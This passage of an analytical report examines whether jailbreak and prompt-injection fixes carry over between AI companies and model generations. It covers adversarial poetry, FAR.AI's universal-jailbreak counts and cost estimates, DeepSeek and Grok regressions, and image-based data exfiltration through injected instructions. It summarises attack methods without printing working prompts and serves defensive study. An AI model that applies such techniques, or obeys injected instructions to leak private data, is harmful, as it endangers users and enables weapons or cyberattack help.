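The eight affected services may have fewer than eight separate flaws. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so the ChatGPT and Copilot cases might count as one under the CVE Program's rule. The notice also omits success rates and model versions, and the center considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own.

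The center told five of the companies about the jailbreaks on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the notice on 25 April. DeepSeek is the only company with a statement on record. The center lists the status of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as unknown, and has no entry for Microsoft. It nevertheless wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some may well have done so, but the entries don't show which or when.

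The center names DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks, but DeepSeek's own entry is "Not Affected" for the first and "Unknown" for the second. DeepSeek had replied that the model made up the system prompt and "internal parameters" in the reported example, so no real information had leaked. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek therefore seems to have accepted that the jailbreak worked while denying that it was a vulnerability. The center lists eight services as affected, but no company is marked as affected in its own entry.

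The lists include systems that were vulnerable in the spring of 2025, but no fix dates or later retests, so we can't use them to calculate how often fixes carried over between companies.

### Requests written as verse

A list of affected services also can't show whether some were much harder to attack than others. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues measured this for one technique, writing the harmful request as a poem. They used DeepSeek's R1 model to turn 1,200 harmful requests from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons into verse. They then sent the original and verse versions of each request once to each of 25 models from nine companies, using the companies' default safety settings.

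| Company | Attack success rate, plain requests | Attack success rate, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Every company's models answered more harmful requests when they were written as poems, with increases ranging from 3 percentage points at Anthropic to 62 at DeepSeek. How often a model answered plain requests didn't reliably predict how often it would answer poems. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered only 2.9% of the plain requests, not much more than Anthropic's models, but 55.4% of the poems. Most of these companies had trained their models to refuse harmful requests in their usual form, but only two had safeguards that mostly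 held against the poems.

Those two did less well against 20 poems the researchers wrote by hand, in English and Italian. The poems worked 10% to 45% of the time on the three Claude models and every time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 62% across all 25 models. Each poem counts for five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But Anthropic's 5.2% in the larger test probably understates what a skilled writer could achieve.

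OpenAI's average combines very different results. The success rate for verse was 6.1% for GPT-5 but 23.3% for gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models. OpenAI can put a classifier in front of GPT-5, but it can't make people who download gpt-oss use one. The comparison doesn't show whether this explains the gap, since the models also differ in other ways.

Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model was the most resistant to harmful requests written as verse. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand the metaphors well enough to find the harmful request. If so, the resistance came from the model's limited ability rather than a safety fix, and a later, more capable model could lose it.

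The differences between companies are more reliable than the exact rates. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked 600 of them. The judges could count an answer as unsafe if the model went along with a harmful request, which is a low bar. One judge was DeepSeek's R1, which had also written the verse.

### Why the same attack works on different models

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that attacks they had developed on open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots. The same year, Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses. A model's safety rules can conflict with its other goals, and its safety training may not cover every kind of text it can understand. Jailbreaks written in verse seem to exploit the second weakness, but that weakness alone doesn't explain why some attacks transfer between two models and others don't.

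In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that a jailbreak's strength and the similarity between two models help predict whether it will transfer from one to the other. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times each on 20 open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Another model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (full help with the harmful request).

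The first factor is the jailbreak's strength, which is its average score over the ten answers. A jailbreak counted as a success if its best score passed 0.5. Suppose two jailbreaks both get the homework assistant to give away an answer. One scores 0.9 on all ten tries, while the other scores 0.9 once and zero nine times. Both are successes, but the first has a strength of 0.9 and the second only 0.09, so the first is more likely to work on a rival's assistant.

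How much better depends on the second factor, the similarity between the two models. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts that it treats as alike have similar lists. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each one's 100 nearest neighbours in every model. They then compared two models at a time:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

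If two models agreed on 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, they would share 60 out of 140 distinct neighbours, a similarity of about 43%. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure reflects how the models represent ordinary text, not what each model refuses.

The researchers measured transfer from one model to another by comparing a jailbreak that worked on the second model with one that didn't, and calculating how likely it was that the successful one had been stronger on the first model. A probability of 50% would mean that a jailbreak's strength on the first model didn't help predict whether it would work on the second. No pair of very similar models had a low probability, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The probability was more closely related to similarity among models with at least 14 billion weights.

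This tests prediction, so it doesn't give the share of jailbreaks that transfer. A jailbreak's strength on one model could perfectly predict whether it works on another, even if only a handful do. Also, in about 30% of the pairs, both models came from the same company. Still, the result offers a plausible reason why companies that never share code have the same flaws. If their models represent text in similar ways, the same unusual wording may get past the safety training of both.

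The researchers ran these open-weight models without a separate classifier. A commercial product may have one, and it may differ from anything a rival uses.

### Sixty-seven techniques against four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the latest flagship models from four companies with whatever safeguards the companies had put around them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers tested them over two separate weeks, starting on 29 June and 13 July 2026.

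The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and the team came up with a few itself. They usually adapted a technique instead of copying a known prompt, because they expected companies to have blocked widely shared prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations picked at random and another 500 picked by an experienced tester.

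They tried these on requests for dangerous help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. Combinations that passed both stages were tested on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and those that worked on at least 75% of them counted as universal jailbreaks.

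| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

None of the 1,000 random combinations passed the test, but others might. By a common statistical rule of thumb, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would pass. The share was 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 77% for the expert's combinations.

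The expert mostly found better ways to attack the same weak points. Across the five domains on Grok and Gemini, random combinations of techniques succeeded more often where the expert's combinations did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. Some techniques worked well on both models and in every domain, while others helped only on one model or in certain domains.

The makers of Grok and Gemini probably didn't intend to allow these requests. Without a jailbreak, all four models refused nearly all of them. When Timm and colleagues asked whether each request was harmful, the models classified almost every one as harmful or refused to consider it.

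### The cost of finding a jailbreak

The average cost in the table is what FAR.AI spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, the average in the cyberattack domain alone was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated the cost of stopping at the first. Their imagined attacker makes eight attempts with each combination, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 attempts to confirm that it is reliable. Roughly,

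expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs 35 cents, so trying 50 combinations costs $17.50. The estimate from the full formula is higher if the successful combinations are near copies, because the attacker then has fewer distinct chances to succeed.

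By this measure, a universal jailbreak outside biology cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The estimate was at least $14,200 for both models in biology, and for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which makes them more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

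### Errors and conflicts of interest

An automated evaluator identified successful jailbreaks by checking whether each answer helped with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful content. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers themselves and found that the evaluator had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The misses probably lowered the counts for Grok and Gemini. A combination that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just short of the threshold, if the evaluator missed 23.6% of its successes.

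The evaluator's miss rate on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown because the staff found no real jailbreaks in the 100 answers they checked from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They initially marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as jailbroken, all of which the evaluator had missed, but reversed all five in a blind second review. The evaluator may be worse at spotting jailbreaks on these companies' models, but the sample gives no sign of enough missed jailbreaks to close such a large gap.

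The test covered only fixed attacks in a chat. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses, which cost more but can work better against strong safeguards. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Claude Fable 5 may have done better because FAR.AI tested it after Anthropic had improved the classifier in response to Amazon's jailbreak. In its announcement, FAR.AI cautions that a good result on the leaderboard doesn't show that a model is safe.

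FAR.AI also works with companies it ranks. Gleave, who leads the nonprofit, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it tests models before release for many leading developers. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that its work with OpenAI on GPT-5 and a persuasion benchmark it disclosed led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. These relationships are a reason for some caution about OpenAI's perfect score, although Google also made fixes after FAR.AI's work and Gemini still did badly.

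More recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. In a November 2026 competition, testers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the lowest and highest rates among 24 models. On a separate benchmark for chemical weapons, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are for single attempts, so they can't show whether Google has closed the gap in universal jailbreaks. Even at OpenAI's lower rate on the chemical weapons benchmark, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

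### Common weaknesses, uneven defences

Different companies' models often share weaknesses, but their defences differ. Two jailbreaks with nearly the same wording worked on most of the major chatbots in 2025, and writing requests in verse raised the success rate for all nine companies' models. But verse worked far less often on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than on the others, and FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the four models and none for the other two.

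The weaker companies rank differently depending on the attack. In the verse test, Grok models answered about half as often as Gemini models, but FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for Grok than for Gemini. The two tests used different models, so this could reflect changes over time. Each company may also have fixed some weaknesses but not others, in which case a single ranking would not show where fixes are missing.

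Biology is a partial exception. The cost analysis includes no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, although an expert had found some for Grok 4.5's predecessor. All four companies seem to block many biological requests before the model starts to answer. When Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, these blocks stopped at least 80% of the biological ones at every company. The blocks stopped all the cyberattack requests to Claude and most of those to GPT, but none of those to Gemini or Grok.

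Google and SpaceXAI therefore appear to have a type of defence that they hadn't extended to cyberattacks. This suggests the gap reflects their priorities, or the difficulty of separating harmful requests from legitimate security work, more than a lack of know-how. The evidence is incomplete because the blocking rates come from plain requests, and a jailbreak might get past the same filter. Defences other than blocking can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped less than 3% of the chemical requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal chemical jailbreak for it.

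### The Minimal Standard as a measure of fix transfer

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed industry minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it by using reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the 67 techniques reliably gets dangerous help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that developers have described publicly and that more than one developer already uses. These defences include monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals, and screening requests and answers with separate filters.

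A model that falls short of the standard is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop, so the standard roughly measures how well fixes for a whole class of attacks transfer between companies. Anthropic introduced its main jailbreak classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. A year later, Google and SpaceXAI still had models that fell short. That is far slower than the 35-day median that Lin, Hassan and Adams found for shared software flaws. The comparison is harsh, though, because a company can often install or copy a software patch, whereas Timm and colleagues think the best AI safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

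The test still can't measure how often safety fixes carry over between companies. It serves as a retest, but nobody ran the same combinations on all four companies' models in May 2025, when the first defences appeared, so there is no record of which models were vulnerable then. Even with that record, a pass by an OpenAI model wouldn't show whether OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's published work on classifiers or developed its defences independently.

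Failure is just as hard to interpret. Google or SpaceXAI may have copied a rival's methods for biology but not for cyberattacks, or tried them in other areas and found that they blocked too many legitimate users. The standard has no limit on false alarms, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass the chemical part. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests, but the researchers didn't report how many harmless questions the filters would also have blocked. FAR.AI's announcement describes security as "a choice, not a limit of technology". That may be right, but for some companies, choosing to stop more attacks could mean turning away more legitimate users.

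Future improvements will also be difficult to trace. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication, so if the next Gemini or Grok passes, the reason could be FAR.AI's findings rather than anything Anthropic or OpenAI did. Researchers could check this using similar attacks that FAR.AI says it held back, which the companies have never seen. If a new model resisted the tested attacks much better than the withheld ones, the report would be the likely cause. If it resisted both equally well, its maker probably built a broader defence, and only the company's own records could show where the idea came from.

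## Does a fix carry over to the same company's next model?

A company can carry its own fixes forward without help from rivals, because it knows what it changed and can keep the report, the training examples and the tests. But developers usually train a major new AI model from scratch rather than editing the old one's code, so the new model lacks any correction they taught the old one unless they teach it again. In ordinary software such as WebKit, by contrast, the 2013 repair stayed in the program until a developer removed part of it in 2016.

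Besides repeating the training, a company can reuse an old classifier that checks the text of requests and answers, which can screen any model. Classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity don't carry over, because the patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Training an existing model further to make a new version can also damage a fix. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security in AI-written code, cites evidence that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, in some categories more than others.

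### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

DeepSeek provides a clear case of a flaw carrying over to the next model. FAR.AI's researchers took a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that someone had posted on social media and tried it unchanged on the successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the new model refused every harmful request the team made directly, but answered all of them when the team used the old jailbreak. The requests covered subjects from biological weapons to cyberattacks. The attack took about 15 minutes of work. Two other attacks, from well-known families, each succeeded 99.6% of the time and took at most two and a half hours.

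Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have screened requests with a classifier. They conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards failed to address the known flaw. They don't mention an earlier fix in V3.2, so this may be a flaw DeepSeek never fixed rather than a regression.

A broader test gave a very different result for the same model. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across all the systems tested, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a smaller share of unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without. Both results can be right, because an average over many attacks can be low even if one of them works every time, and the benchmark may not have included the jailbreak FAR.AI used. A company that checked only the average could release a model without noticing that a public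 jailbreak for its predecessor still worked.

### One prompt, several generations

In another 2026 test, an independent researcher tried one jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies. The jailbreak combines several published techniques, but the researcher has not released the prompt. Each model received 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers, and only a perfect score, given for specific and convincing help, counted as a success. The researcher tested most models twice, once with reasoning off or minimal and once with high reasoning.

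| Company | Model | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% each | 0% each |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
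| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |

DeepSeek's models didn't improve, which agrees with FAR.AI's result. Google's models improved a lot but still had the flaw, and with reasoning on, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K3 resisted every attempt with reasoning on, and in at least 86% of those cases its reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak. With reasoning off, the attack still worked a fifth of the time, so the model's protection depends partly on a setting that users can change.

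Companies seem to have fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered 99.4% of the requests. With the later Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's service returned empty answers to 114 of the 179 requests without reasoning and to all 179 with reasoning, so much of the resistance probably came from filters around the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never returned an empty answer, which suggests that its resistance came from training, although a filter could also reply with a written refusal. Meta may be able to keep its filters for the next model, whereas Anthropic would have to repeat the training.

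The results come from one prompt, so a company that did well may have blocked that prompt and little else. The researcher began reporting the prompt to companies in September 2025, before several of the newer models came out, and some developers may have trained against it directly. The automated judge also made mistakes, though the researcher's checks suggest it misclassified only about 1% of the successes. None of the 23 models came from OpenAI.

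### Jailbreaks that everyone has had time to study

*JailMeter* (2026) applied 11 published jailbreak methods to four Llama and eight GPT models. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within the same family. This could mean that developers kept their fixes, or that newer models are harder to jailbreak by any method.

Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, also uses well-documented jailbreaks. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of them. Every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half, and some resisted as few as 27%. Google DeepMind helps support Phare, so a bias against Google seems unlikely. Gemini 3 Pro's better result is consistent with the 23-model test, where its attack success rate without reasoning was 39 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5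 Pro's.

Models that reason before answering did better in Phare, particularly when a request was presented as something legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Berenstein cautions that reasoning may not be the cause, because developers had also changed their training methods and data.

Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* of more than 50 models found that newer models are generally safer, but their resistance to encoded requests has stopped improving. Larger models resist these requests less well, probably because they are better at decoding them. As with requests written in verse, a more capable successor may therefore fail a test that its predecessor passed, even if the company kept every fix.

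At least one company has largely stopped this kind of attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with encodings, role-play and other fixed disguises. Of almost 47,000 attempts on each model, 0.17% worked on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

### Better in one area, worse in another

A new model can match or improve on its predecessor's defences in one domain and be weaker in others. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 two weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Their expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they found about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Random combinations also produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

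The count of zero universal jailbreaks for biology may be too low. FAR.AI's automated evaluator missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other domain, so even a combination that worked on every request could fall short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak. But the same evaluator found 10 on Grok 4.3, so the biological safeguards probably improved, though some jailbreaks may remain. In the 23-model test, the visible parts of newer Grok models' reasoning often mentioned a biological risk flag just before a refusal, which also suggests that SpaceXAI had added a safeguard specifically for biology.

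Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found a similar split at Anthropic. The study used another AI model to attack Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests. In one attack, which Franco calls adaptive search, the attacking model revised its prompts in response to the target's answers. In the other, it rewrote the request once to make it more persuasive. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

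| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Child safety requests, adaptive search | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity requests, both types | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was easier to jailbreak than either. Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. However, the success rate of adaptive search on child safety requests nearly halved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

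Some of the decline may not be real, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 later than the others and used a newer attacking model, which may have been stronger. Franco notes that a stronger attacker shouldn't have improved the child safety results, but considers the exact size of the decline uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the decline is real, but nobody has done so.

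Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search worked 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a fairly small difference. Anthropic had said in June that it would keep working to reduce false alarms on Fable 5, and a more permissive filter could explain part of the change. A filter change can't easily explain why persuasion worked in 0.7% of answered attempts on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

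Fable 5.1 kept most of the improvement in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model has additional safeguards for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Attacks succeeded most often in other areas, with rates of 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation and 31.7% for white-collar crime. This suggests a fix is more likely to last where the company keeps investing in the whole domain.

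*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, attributes improvements in safeguards to companies' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. The speaker's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests.

These swings also make it risky to compare only two versions. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, comparing only the first and newest models from Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot would show a narrowing gap between how well their code works and how secure it is, but would miss that the gap had widened in between. Comparing only Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.1 would likewise show a modest decline, but would miss the much more resistant model Anthropic released between them.

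### A specific fix or stronger safeguards?

When a new model resists an old jailbreak, its maker may have trained it against that jailbreak or made it harder to jailbreak in general. Testers can tell which by trying prompts the company has never seen, such as the attacks that FAR.AI held back.

Grok 4.5 looks closer to a fix for one specific jailbreak. In the 23-model test, that jailbreak succeeded once in 358 attempts, with and without reasoning, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the same model. The two tests used different requests and judges, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The 23-model test's researcher had also found the older Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but measured a success rate of only 11.2% in a later retest. SpaceXAI apparently strengthened Grok 4's safeguards after releasing it, though the company hasn't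 confirmed that it targeted this jailbreak.

OpenAI designed a test that helps separate the two explanations. The company collected jailbreak prompts that attacking models had written to get past earlier GPT models, and ran them on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

| Category | Refused by GPT-5.5 | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra | Astra's minimum for the unfamiliar attacker |
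|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

OpenAI gives a single refusal rate for each category, but we can work out the minimum in the last column. Suppose Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers. All its failures would then be in the other half, and

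minimum refusal rate for the unfamiliar attacker = 2 × overall refusal rate − 100%

For cybersecurity, this is 83% (2 × 91.5% − 100%). Astra must therefore have learned more than to recognise the prompts of the attackers it trained against, although the unfamiliar attacker may have used similar techniques.

The size of the improvement is less meaningful, because the attackers wrote these prompts to exploit the older models' weaknesses, so those models' scores are low by design. A new model with different weaknesses would probably do better on them even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI's other test is more convincing on this point. Its attackers adjusted to Astra's answers over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

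GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 in most categories of the fixed test, which covered the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company improved those classifiers for GPT-5.6 and then worked more on the model itself for Astra. This may be why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were easy to jailbreak without their classifiers.

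### Developers' own regression tests

Developers have the best records for checking whether old fixes still work in new models, but their published comparisons don't always show whether they do. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 on its safeguard tests. The company had also updated its tracking and surveillance tests to reflect new threats. Updating a test makes it more relevant to current attacks, but a company that discards the old version can no longer tell whether a particular flaw has stayed fixed.

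In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described regression testing, in which it reruns old jailbreaks to ensure that "all jailbreaks found from our previous testing periods remain covered". Two days later, in the system card, it reported "no material regressions" among the historical jailbreaks it had evaluated. This test included the product's safeguards as well as the model.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Neither the previously reported jailbreaks nor systematic variations of them produced a successful attack on the benchmark. A separate search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against those.

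The variations matter because a test of the original attack can miss a flaw that returns by another route, as the old WebKit test did. OpenAI's results suggest that its cybersecurity fixes carried over to Astra and covered close variations of the old attacks, but not every new technique. Outsiders can't judge how thorough the check was, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of old jailbreaks or define a "material" regression. ExploitBench also counts a jailbreak as a success only if it produces a working exploit, so a jailbreak that got useful help from Astra but fell short of that would not count.

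## Why does the same prompt-injection flaw appear in one product after another?

Many companies have built products that let a model act on a stranger's hidden instructions, sometimes years after another company fixed the same flaw. The cause lies partly in the models and partly in the products.

### Trusted and untrusted text in one stream

As David C argued, language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. When an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise an email, the model receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the email itself as one sequence of text. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes this mixing of trusted and untrusted text as the core of prompt injection. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, has reported such flaws to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others.

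A product can label outside text and tell the model not to obey it, but this only helps if the model follows that instruction. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI products to find their flaws, warns that developers must assume a model given untrusted input "will produce arbitrary output" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Web programmers once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Rehberger points out that they now have precise rules for preventing it, but that no such rules exist for prompt injection.

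Every product built on a language model therefore starts with the same weakness, whichever company trained the model.

### What the model can reach

The harm injected text can do depends on what the product lets the model access. In David C's recruitment example, a model that can only score CVs can at worst give a wrong score. If it can also open other candidates' files and contact outside websites, text hidden in a CV could make it send those files to a stranger.

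Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a public record of prompt-injection attacks, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) applied the idea to the document app Notion, which had just added AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). According to the post, this combination is "basically the point of AI agents".

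An early flaw in Google's Vertex AI was harder to exploit because one condition was missing. The product could leak data, but it couldn't fetch outside content by itself, so a user would have had to paste in the attacker's text. *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, rates the flaw as medium for this reason, and Google considered an attack unlikely.

A company can prevent data theft by removing any one of the three conditions. Willison thinks the easiest to remove is generally the ability to send data out.

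### Three years of leaking images

The same kind of data leak has recurred across chat products, many of which display images from web addresses that the model supplies. The user's browser requests the image automatically, and the request can carry text to whoever runs the site. A model that follows injected instructions can therefore leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft and OpenAI both received reports of this flaw in April 2023.

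The table lists some of the documented cases. Several of the dates come from posts on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, such as *Bing Chat*, *Hacking Google Bard* and *GitHub Copilot Chat*. The others come from Willison (2024), the security company PromptArmor, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw.

| Product | Reported | Fixed | Type of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
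| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | Images load only from a few trusted sites |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, web app only | Product checks each address before loading the image |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | By 4 November 2023 | Unclear; images still load |
| Writer | 29 November 2023 | By 18 December 2023 | Not described |
| NotebookLM (Google) | December 2023 | 18 April 2024 | Not described |
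| GitHub Copilot Chat (Microsoft) | 25 February 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | Product apparently stopped displaying images |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | Server-side changes, including removal of some links and images from incoming text |
| HuggingChat (Hugging Face) | 1 December 2025 | No reply before publication | None announced |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | Repair to the way AI edits documents |

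Microsoft fixed the flaw in Bing Chat in 68 days, while OpenAI took more than eight months to partly fix it. OpenAI knew about the flaw throughout, but had told the people who reported it that this was a feature it didn't plan to address, according to SecurityWeek. Before OpenAI acted, Anthropic had also fixed the leak in Claude, as Rehberger noted in Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

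Fixes also failed to spread within companies. Rehberger's 2024 paper lists 11 systems in which he found the leak. Five belong to Google, and three to Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. After Microsoft fixed Bing Chat, he found a variant in the company's Azure AI Playground and then a very similar flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat. In the title of his post on Google AI Studio, he calls the leak there a "possible regression".

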